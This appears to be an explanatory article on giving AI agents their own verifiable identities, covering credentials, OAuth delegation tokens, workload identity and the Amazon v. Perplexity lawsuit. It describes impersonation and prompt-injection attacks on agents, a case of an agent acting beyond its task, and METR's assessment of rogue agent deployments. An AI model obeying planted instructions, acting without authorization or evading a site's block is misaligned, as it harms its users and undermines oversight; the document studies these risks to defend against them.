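# Verifiable identities for individual AI agents and how they limit impersonation

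## What it means for an AI agent to have an identity

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, accounts or other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. Another system, such as a code repository or a bank, has to accept or refuse each action. When a person is acting, that decision depends on an identity, which consists of a name or number that stands for one party and a way for that party to prove the name or number is its own. The proof is called a credential and may be a password, a token or a certificate.

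Many agents have no identity in this sense. They use the login of whoever started them, or an account shared by several agents or people. According to industry figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and others let them inherit a human's credentials.

The proposal to give each agent an identity that others can check is a few years old. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared such an identity to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that plane's maintenance and incident history. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

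In a hypothetical example, Ana works for a company and runs two agents. A1 is a coding agent that fixes bugs, and A2 is an invoice agent that compares incoming invoices with purchase orders. Both can access the company's code repository, A1 because it works on the code and A2 because the company keeps its supplier list there.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. A1 and A2 may well use the same model, along with thousands of agents at other companies. A harness surrounds the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines the harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run. The harness and its settings turn a general model into an invoice agent.

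When Ana gives A1 a task, the harness starts an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own task and session. A session is the stretch of work whose history the model can see. If she opens a second window and gives A1 another bug, there are two instances. Either can start subagents, which are further instances that each take a piece of the job. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance, because the history has forked.

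"A1" can therefore mean a model, a configuration that Ana set up last month, a process on a server at two minutes past ten, or one of five subagents. Otsuka and colleagues separate these levels and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. Two agents built on the same weights (the numbers that training produces) have the same model identity, so a name for the model can't distinguish A1 from A2. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. A name for the process identifies exactly one of them, but that process may have ended by the time someone asks about it.

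OpenAI recommends identifying an agent by combining a list of the software behind it, an identity for the running program, an identity for the task, and often identifiers for the client and session. The US standards agency NIST has left open whether the information in an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with each task, a question it put to the public in its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

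The right level at which to assign an identity depends on what the identity is for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and enlists agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors there were. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which treats the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise them.

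Thin identity is not quite enough for Ana's employer, since both agents trace back to Ana, and thick identity is more than the employer needs. Most of the engineering proposals fall in between. They are meant to distinguish A1 from A2 and record who is responsible for each, without making claims about what either agent wants.

### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Identity supports three different jobs, and a system can do one well while failing at the others.

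Authentication means checking that a party is who it says it is. When an agent works for a person, the service has to authenticate both the agent's software and the user, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. The service also has to capture the user's intent to delegate particular permissions.

Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug. The agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft of the change, but it may not put code into production. Proving its identity does not give the agent any additional permissions.

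Attribution means establishing, after an action, which party took it. This depends on records, which are often poor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons investigators may be unable to trace an agent to a responsible person even after finding the agent at fault: the agent used a shared credential, it serves several people and the logs omit whose task it was doing, or the company's identity system never linked it to an owner.

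Tracing an agent to whoever is running it can also fail because the evidence is split between companies. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the affected service usually sees the harmful actions and the accounts behind them, while the model's vendor has detailed logs tied to a customer, but neither has an efficient way to match its records with the other's.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

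To use a password, its holder must hand it over, and anyone who sees it on the way can use it too. Public-key cryptography avoids this weakness. A program generates two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone. The owner computes a digital signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't use that key to produce a new signature.

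A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest methods, shows the arithmetic. Suppose A1's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. A1 connects to the repository and gives its name. The repository picks a random number, say 5, and sends it as a challenge. A1 raises 5 to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14

A1 sends back 14. The repository applies the public key:

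14³ mod 33 = 5

The result matches the challenge, so the program at the other end holds A1's private key. An eavesdropper who recorded the signature, 14, gains little, because the next challenge will be a different number. Keys this small are insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, 7. Real RSA keys typically use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor. The signer also condenses the message into a short digest before signing it.

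The exchange proves possession of a key, but the repository needs a certificate to know whose key it is. The certificate states that a given public key belongs to A1 until a given date, and it is signed by an authority whose public key the repository already trusts. Browsers check the names of websites in the same way. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks the authority makes before signing it, so some authorities first require attestation, which is evidence about what a program is and where it is running.

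After a party has proved its identity, a system commonly issues it a token, a short piece of data that grants certain rights for a limited time. Most tokens in everyday use are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that a client can present such a token without further proof that the client is entitled to it. If A2 leaks a bearer token into a chat message, anyone who reads the message can use it until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

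With proof of possession, the token carries a reference to a public key, and the presenter must sign a challenge to show that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. In the design that Otsuka and colleagues describe, each request needs a new signature covering the type of operation, the address, the time and a one-time random value.

Stronger authentication methods cost more to run, so Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* suggests matching the method to the risk. A shared secret may be enough for a low-risk agent in a controlled environment. As the risk rises, the next step is certificates at both ends of the connection, followed by statements that the agent signs with its private key.

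Two limits apply however strong the method is. First, a private key is data, so unless special hardware holds it, someone can copy it along with the agent, and the two copies then produce equally valid signatures. Second, and more important for agents than for most software, current mechanisms authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the "container" of identity and not its content. A valid signature shows which key was used, but not whether the agent holding it was doing its job or had been diverted by something it had just read.

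### Forms of impersonation

Impersonation means acting so that a system or a person takes one party for another. It need not involve theft, or even bad intent.

The most common case is an agent using a human's account, usually with that person's permission. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement "impersonation", in which A receives B's rights and, within the limits of the token, is "indistinguishable from B". They contrast it with delegation, in which A keeps its own identity and a single token can name both parties. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), when an agent borrows a person's credential, no one can distinguish its actions from that person's in downstream logs.

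An agent may also act through the wrong person's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents whose memory contains several people's logins. The test takes place in a simulated collection of apps with a store of logins from 99 users, and the agent is supposed to use only the account of the person who set the task. An agent that picks the wrong login impersonates another user by mistake.

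An agent can also pose as another agent. Chan and colleagues observe that a name alone doesn't prevent this, because any attacker can copy a name into a request. They also describe two attacks that involve IDs. In ID spoofing, the attacker invents an ID and pretends that a trusted issuer made it. Requiring the issuer's signature prevents this. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different instance. The ID's signature is still valid, so the defence has to tie the ID to the instance using it.

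Impersonation may deceive other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) sets up a coordinating agent with four subagents and, in one condition, swaps the names it sees for two of them while leaving the programs behind those names unchanged. One operator can also pass off many clones as independent parties, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that such swarms could manipulate markets or evade reputation systems.

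Finally, an outsider can deceive an agent by posing as its owner. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the permanent user ID behind the name and detected the impersonation. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and began preparing a privileged shutdown of the system. The agent had failed to authenticate the human, a problem separate from the validity of its own credentials.

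Prompt injection is related to these cases, but the attacker does not need a false identity. Someone plants text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. If that happens to A2, the repository receives a harmful request from the real A2, with a valid credential.

### How agents differ from employees and ordinary programs

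Companies already manage identities for staff and for conventional software. Agents resemble both and fit the arrangements for neither.

Organizations create an employee's account when the person joins, update it when they change jobs, and close it when they leave. An agent's operator, by contrast, can start a hundred copies of it at once, each with the same configuration and, if the operator is careless, the same key. Some copies will exist for only seconds, and a process that requires a manager to approve each new account cannot keep up with them. By the time anyone investigates, the logs may be the only evidence left.

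Ordinary programs also run in many short-lived copies, and engineers have good tools for identifying them. But a conventional program does roughly what its developers wrote, so anyone who knows which program is calling can largely predict what it will do. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would each respond if they found a software subscription about to lapse while processing invoices. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and asks a superior. The program stops, because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount might both be within its limits, although nobody authorized it to sign a contract.

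An agent's behaviour can change while its identity stays the same. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved an internal incident-response agent to a newer model in November 2025 but changed nothing else, including its tools, permissions and instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that the human had not arrived, and asked another agent to write a fix without being told to. A person reviewed the code before it went live, so no harm resulted. The agent had the same name and rights as the week before, but its operators had never seen it do this.

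Agents can also be persuaded to reveal secrets. People can too, but an agent reads far more text from strangers, and it might repeat a password in its working context like any other text. Kalyanasundaram cites a demonstration from May 2025 in which a malicious post on the code-hosting site GitHub led an AI assistant to leak data from its user's private repositories. One precaution is to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them. Clinton writes that in the remote version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a separate proxy adds the real credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent's environment never contains them.

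### Three actors, one login

Suppose now that Ana takes the easy route and lets A1 and A2 use her own login. One morning the repository records this:

| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | ana | Opened the invoice parser |
| 10:02:14 | ana | Changed the invoice parser |
| 10:02:15 | ana | Opened the supplier list |
| 10:02:19 | ana | Changed a supplier's bank details |
| 10:03:40 | ana | Approved the change to the bank details |

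A week later, the company finds that it has paid a fraudster. The parser change looks like A1's work, but only judging by its subject matter. The new bank details could have come from Ana, from A2 acting on text that someone planted in an invoice, from A1 going beyond the bug it was assigned, or from an outsider with a stolen copy of Ana's token. The approval in the last line is the most serious problem. The company requires a human to approve such changes, and the repository counted the approval as human because it came from Ana's account. Ana says she approved nothing, and this log can't be used to check whether that is true.

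The people responding to the fraud want to stop whichever actor made the change, but the only thing they can disable at the repository is Ana's login. That locks out Ana and both agents, including the one that was fixing bugs.

Three separate accounts would remove some of this uncertainty, because the second column would read "ana", "A1" or "A2". But if A2 had followed a planted instruction, the entry would correctly read "A2" without showing who wrote the instruction. And if A1 could still find Ana's password on her laptop, an entry under "ana" would prove little more than before.

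People who build and study AI agents disagree about what identity an agent should have. Some would let an agent act as its user, because the person at the keyboard is responsible for what happens there. Clinton accepts this for an employee's personal assistant, but finds accountability ambiguous once an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching. Others would give every agent its own account, which the company issues and can withdraw. A third group focuses on agents that deal with strangers, with no common employer to vouch for them, and wants agents to carry signed credentials that any party can check. Sceptics would limit what any agent can do instead of relying on identity, because a correctly identified agent can still do damage.

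They differ on three questions: whether distinct identities expose an agent that is using a human's account, whether those identities hold up when a red team (which attacks a system with its owner's permission) attempts impersonation, and whether responders can use them to stop A2 while Ana and A1 keep working.

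## The case for letting an agent act as its user

Ana has already chosen the simplest arrangement. She signs in to the repository, A1 works inside her session, and the repository treats A1's requests as hers. Nobody has to register the agent or change the repository. Many agents work this way, including browser assistants that click through websites while the user is logged in, and coding agents that run on the user's laptop with the user's stored credentials.

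Convenience explains a lot of this, but there are also reasons of principle. Ana decided to use A1, gave it the task and can stop it, so her employer knows whom to ask if it breaks something. Clinton describes Anthropic's own agents as falling at two ends of a range. At one end are service accounts, each of which does a single job for the business and has no human identity attached. At the other end, an employee uses a chat interface or a personal assistant under their own login and is responsible for the outcome, as they are for anything else they do under that login. Giving the agent a separate name could even weaken that responsibility, because people could blame the agent instead.

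Acting as the user also limits what the agent can access. If Ana can't open the payroll system, neither can A1 while it works as her, and the company doesn't need a new policy to prevent it. Accounts created for software often have too much access. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry report that counted about 144 non-human identities in companies for every human one, and found that the overwhelming majority had more privileges than they needed.

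An agent that acts as its user can use services designed for people without any changes to them. As Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, a browser agent uses the same links, buttons and form fields as its user, so a website doesn't have to build anything for it. The user doesn't need the website's permission either, which the post presents as an advantage. People already choose browsers that block advertisements, translate pages or change the typeface. Executives have long had assistants to do their clerical work, and on this view an agent gives the same help to people who could never afford an assistant.

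### A ceiling set for a person

A1 needs to read and change the invoice parser. Ana can do that, but she can also change a supplier's bank details and approve the change. So can an agent working in her session. The company gave her those rights assuming she would use them at a human pace and with some sense of her job.

Clinton compares an agent that drifts from its user's intentions to an insider attack, in which someone misuses their legitimate access. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

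An agent with its user's access rights can do even more at a company that builds AI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether they had the ability, inclination and chance to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but couldn't make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Outsiders can check only part of the basis for this conclusion, because the companies could redact non-public information or withdraw without notice. METR did not attribute the risk to agents using employees' logins, but if an employee's rights are enough to start more agents on the company's computers, limiting an agent to those rights provides little protection.

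A company can sometimes give an agent less access than its user has, even when the agent works in the user's session, although Kalyanasundaram argues that no boundary can do this. Clinton writes that in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, administrators choose which outside systems the agent may connect to, and each employee then authorizes their own account. Administrators can also remove single actions, so that an agent can search records but not delete them. These limits are in the agent's software and don't change the employee's own rights. They work as long as the agent can reach a system only through tools the company controls. An agent with an open browser or a command line has other routes, and Clinton warns that it could use an engineer's browser to delete something in production.

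The more familiar objection is that the logs show the human's name, as the repository's log did for every entry on the morning of the fraud. Cowork partly addresses this by recording every tool the agent used, whether the call succeeded, and the user and session. An investigator could compare that record with the repository's. But the repository still can't distinguish Ana from A1 when a request arrives, so it can't apply a rule such as "only a person may approve this".

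Delegation is a better answer for those who defend letting an agent use its user's identity. The token still names Ana as the person for whom the work is done, but it also names the agent doing it.

### OAuth

Delegation builds on OAuth, the standard behind buttons that offer to connect one application to another. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. According to Booth and colleagues, it is also the main method of authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to tools and data. If Ana connects A1 to the repository through her company's login server, the usual sequence is this:

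1. A1's harness opens a page of the login server in Ana's browser. The request names the client, which is the program asking for access, and lists the rights it wants. It also includes a hash of a secret that the harness has just generated. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original.
2. Ana signs in on that page, so A1 never handles her password. The server shows her which client wants which rights, and she agrees.
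3. The server sends her browser back to the harness with a code that works once.
4. The harness sends the code and the original secret directly to the server. The server hashes the secret and checks that the result matches the hash from the first step. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret.
5. The server issues an access token, which expires after a short time, and sometimes a refresh token with which the harness can obtain new ones.
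6. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The repository checks that the login server issued it, that it has not expired and that it covers the action.

This is already much better than sharing a password. A1 can have permission to read code and propose changes while Ana keeps the right to approve them, and she can withdraw A1's access without changing her own login.

However, the record of who acted is still incomplete. The token represents Ana's authority. It may also identify the client, but that identifier commonly stands for a whole product or installation, so five subagents running in the same harness would share it. Some services log only the account.

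### Token exchange and the "act" field

RFC 8693, a standard by Jones and colleagues, defines a way to exchange one token for another. The harness sends the login server a subject token, which represents Ana, and may add an actor token, which represents A1. The server checks the tokens, applies the company's policy and returns a new token for a particular service.

Whether the result is impersonation or delegation depends on what the server puts in the new token. For impersonation, it names only Ana. For delegation, it names Ana in a field called "sub", short for subject, and A1 in a field called "act", for actor. A delegation token for the two of them could contain the following:

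```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a1" },
  "scope": "code:read code:propose",
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796379300
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. "Scope" lists the rights. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry, here fifteen minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The login server signs the whole token, so A1 can't remove its own name or add a right without making the signature invalid. If someone at the company had set the server to issue impersonation tokens instead, the token would lack the "act" line but could otherwise be identical.

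The standard also lets Ana's token include a field, "may_act", that specifies who may act on her behalf. A login server that enforces this field would refuse a request from any other agent that had obtained her token.

Now suppose A1 starts a subagent to search the code for other uses of the parser. The subagent needs only to read. A1 presents its delegation token to the login server along with a token for the subagent, and the server issues this:

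```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-a1-search",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a1" }
  },
  "scope": "code:read",
  "iat": 1796378700,
  "exp": 1796379000
}
```

The outer "act" names the party acting now, and the inner one names the party that acted before. Ana is still the subject. The subagent can no longer propose changes, and its token expires before A1's does. Kalyanasundaram treats this narrowing as a requirement, holding that an agent acting for a user must never exceed that user's permissions and that each further exchange should produce a weaker token. RFC 8693 makes such tokens possible, but the login server's policy determines whether a new token is narrower.

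The standard also limits how services may use the chain. A service may consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed for information only. If the company distrusts A1 and tells the repository to refuse it, a repository that follows the rule will still accept the search subagent, because A1 appears only as an earlier actor. To stop the subagent as well, someone has to block it by name or have the login server stop issuing tokens to A1's descendants.

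### Proposals for agents

RFC 8693, published in 2020, was not written with language models in mind. Its "act" field can name an agent but gives little information about what the agent is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens to provide that information and record the user's authorization. An ordinary identity token represents the person, an agent token describes the agent, and a delegation token refers to both, authorizes the agent to act for the person, and sets the limits. A service could then check separately who the user is, what the agent is, and whether the user authorized the agent.

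South and colleagues also suggest translating plain-language instructions into structured rules that a person can inspect and a service can apply. Ana might tell A1 to "fix the parser but stay away from anything to do with payments". An access-control system can't enforce that sentence, but it can enforce a list of the folders A1 may open. The translation may be wrong, since the supplier list could sit in a folder that nobody thought of as payments, but someone can read the rule before the agent starts.

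Standards bodies have developed most of the necessary components but have not finished combining them. The two most important bodies are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, and the OpenID Foundation, whose OpenID Connect adds a way to verify the user's identity. Kalyanasundaram, in a paper for an April 2026 workshop, describes work at both organisations on extending OAuth's delegation rules and on identity statements for agents. One IETF effort, called WIMSE, gives running programs short-lived identities backed by attestation. These identities show which program is calling but not on whose behalf, so the plan is to combine them with "transaction tokens" that carry the identities of the user and the acting agent from one service to the next.

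An agent working on a server has no browser in which to show Ana a consent page, but OpenID Connect already lets the login server send a consent request to her phone and wait for her answer. Kalyanasundaram recommends this for high-stakes actions, such as moving money.

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how organisations should handle authority "on behalf of" a user, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action. Their planned project covers agents inside companies and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. Starting inside companies is sensible because one employer controls the login server and can require its own services to read the "act" field.

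### Where delegation falls short

If Ana's company had used delegation tokens on the morning of the fraud, the repository would have had a second column naming the actor. It could also have automatically refused the last request, the approval, because a token with an agent in the "act" field cannot belong to a person approving something in her own right. The money might then not have been transferred.

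This protection depends on keeping Ana's login away from the agents. If A2 can open a browser in which she is already signed in, its requests carry her session and no "act" field. Investigators who now expect the log to name any agent involved will assume that Ana made those requests herself. Exchanging a token also takes effort, and if a harness instead gives A1's bearer token to each subagent, the log will show A1 doing everything. Proof of possession prevents this only if the harness doesn't also share A1's private key.

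A delegation token also doesn't record why an agent acted. If A2 changed the bank details because of a planted instruction, every field in its token would still be accurate, even though Ana didn't ask for the change or know about it. She had consented to a category of actions an hour or perhaps a month earlier, on a page that could not have listed what A2 would later read.

This is the ambiguous case that Clinton places in the middle of the range. A delegation token identifies which agent acted and for whom, but it doesn't make Ana more attentive. The argument that the person at the keyboard is responsible is weaker when nobody is at the keyboard. If an agent runs overnight for a whole department, it is hard to say whose name belongs in the "sub" field, and giving the agent its own account may be more accurate.

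Finally, the service has to support delegation. Ana's employer can make its repository accept delegation tokens, but it can't make an online shop do so. If a shop doesn't support delegation, or doesn't want agents at all, an agent can shop there only by acting as its user.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

That situation is now the subject of a lawsuit. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. A user who has logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find a product and buy it. The browser sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, where a model works out what to do next. The browser then carries out the servers' instructions on the user's computer. Amazon receives the requests from that computer, inside the user's logged-in session.

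Each request from a browser includes a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. Amazon says Comet used Google Chrome's string. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, found no technical means by which Comet identifies itself, and noted that Comet's requests appear to come from users' home internet addresses.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) says that Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025 and told Perplexity that agents in its store must identify themselves. By Amazon's account, Perplexity refused, Amazon added a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Kaba argues that Amazon needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, and cites reports that prompt injection could make Comet leak private data.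 Kaba also objects that the Assistant may spoil the shopping experience by missing the best price or delivery option.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity rejects the comparison. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," it said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier.

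Educated Guesswork sides with the users. It accepts that prompt injection is a real danger, since a seller could hide instructions in a product photo, but argues that the damage to an Amazon customer would be no worse than from the serious security holes regularly found in every browser. It also considers the borrowed Chrome string less serious than it sounds, because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string includes the names of its rivals for this reason, and the small browsers Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome. Finally, it argues that if a shop's terms could dictate which software a customer uses, another site could use its terms to forbid ad blockers and sue the companies that make them.

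These are good arguments for letting people choose their software, but weaker ones for concealing it. Amazon asked that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decision about whether to admit it. Identification makes that decision easy to enforce, so a vendor that expects a refusal has good reason to keep its agent hidden. Better tokens would not change that incentive, and Educated Guesswork concedes that separate identities for agents work less well when the site isn't cooperating.

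Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. It relied on a 2016 decision about Facebook and the company Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), under that decision a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their logins with it, and continuing after a formal letter telling it to stop counts as unauthorized access. In March 2026 a federal district court in California agreed that the same reasoning probably applied to Perplexity's Comet, and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization whether or not customers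 had given theirs.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on August 4, 2026. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges concluded that the user was the one who had gained access. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

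The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this right both legally and technically. The technical side is less clear. Amazon's lawyer told the judges that the shopping stops without a connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer so that the agent would run without that connection. But it also points out that a vendor can update its browser remotely, and could even send commands unrelated to the user's request, so a request from Ana's computer doesn't prove that Ana is directing it.

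The ruling is a limited victory for the view that an agent may act as its user. The judges confined it to the hacking laws and the facts before them, and said they were not creating a general legal regime for agents. They did not hold that agents may conceal what they are, and in a footnote they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning also creates a risk for users, because if the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer may also be the one who breaks its rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

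Amazon first tried to have the injunction restored, but the Ninth Circuit refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes a shift from hacking law towards contract law. By then, Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. People who sent Muse to the store got a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

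Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision rested on which computer contacted Amazon, so a court could reach a different answer about a version of the agent that works differently, even if its user gave the same permission.

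## The case for giving every agent its own account

Amazon can't make Perplexity register its shopping agent. Ana's employer has more control because it runs the repository, the login server and both agents. It could create separate accounts for A1 and A2 and forbid both agents from using Ana's.

A2's actions would then appear in the log under A2's name, and the company could give A2 narrower permissions than any employee has. A named member of staff would own the account and answer for the agent. The company could also disable A2's account without affecting Ana's login, although work that A2 has already started may continue.

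NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, bases the case mainly on accountability. Security staff have always told people not to share passwords, yet giving personal and company credentials to agents "has quickly become a common pattern". NIST wants agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates them. OpenAI also says that agents inside a company must have distinct identities, even when they work closely with one user. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the US National Security Agency tells developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates, list them in a registry, and refuse any identity or key not listed there.

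Each agent's account should have a named owner, so that people can't simply blame the agent. This addresses the main worry of those who prefer to let agents use a person's login, provided someone keeps the record of owners up to date. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs begins with an inventory of every agent, including its accountable owner, its purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take.

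These recommendations draw on long experience with accounts for staff and servers. NIST based its post on public comments and discussions with industry. Neither NIST nor OpenAI reports a trial in which agents with their own accounts caused less harm than agents without them.

### Working for the business or for one person

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity, with permissions for that job only. He says an agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity rather than borrow the person's login, but each request should carry the person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are permitted to do, and the log shows both names.

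By this test, A2 should run under its own account, because it checks invoices for the whole company. The account could let it read purchase orders and the supplier list and report mismatches, but not change a supplier's bank details.

A1 fixes bugs for Ana, so its requests should carry both names. Suppose Ana may read code, propose changes, approve changes and edit the supplier list, while A1's account may read code, propose changes and restart the test server. When A1 works for Ana, it can do only what both of them may do, which is read code and propose changes. It can't approve changes because its own account lacks that permission, and it can't restart the test server because Ana lacks that permission. A delegation token can carry both names, but the company still has to decide what A1's own account may do.

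This arrangement would have stopped A2 from changing the bank details through its own account on the morning of the fraud. If A2 had followed a planted instruction to change them, the repository would have rejected the change and recorded the attempt under A2's name. But if the company had made A2 responsible for updating bank details, the repository would have accepted the change.

Separate accounts also suit agents that have no single user. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people within one task. If the agent borrowed one person's login, everything it did for the others would be attributed to that person too.

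### How an agent gets its first credential

An account needs a credential, and the quickest way to supply one is to put a password or key in a configuration file. Anyone who reads the file can act as A2. NIST says that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. Moving the key to a secure store doesn't fully solve the problem, because A2 then needs a way to prove its identity to the store.

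Engineers faced this problem with ordinary programs and developed workload identity, in which an organisation's infrastructure issues an identity to a running program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE doesn't ask a program for a password. It relies on what the machine and its operating system can establish about the program. For A2, the process would run as follows:

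1. An administrator registers A2 with the SPIRE server. The entry contains A2's name, the machine where it may run, and conditions the program must meet. For example, it may have to run under the operating-system user "invoice-agent" and come from a file with a particular hash.
2. A small SPIRE program on that machine contacts the server and presents evidence of which machine it is on, such as a document bearing the cloud provider's signature or proof from a security chip. The server checks the evidence and gives this local program a certificate of its own. (SPIRE's documentation calls the local program an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
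3. A2's harness starts and asks the local program for an identity. The local program finds out from the operating system which process is calling, which user it runs as and which file it came from, and compares this with the registered conditions.
4. The local program generates a pair of keys for A2, often in advance, and sends the public key to the server. The server signs a certificate with A2's name on it, which by default lasts one hour. The local program passes the certificate and the private key to the harness.
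5. The harness connects to the repository using mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Normally only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do, and each signs a record of the opening messages with its private key. The repository can then be sure that it is dealing with a holder of A2's key, and A2 that it has reached the real repository.
6. About halfway through the certificate's life, the local program generates new keys and obtains a new certificate. This continues as long as A2 is running and its registration remains in place.

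Nobody has to choose, store or remember a password. A copy of A2's program on an unregistered machine gets no certificate, and someone who steals the certificate and key can use them for an hour at most.

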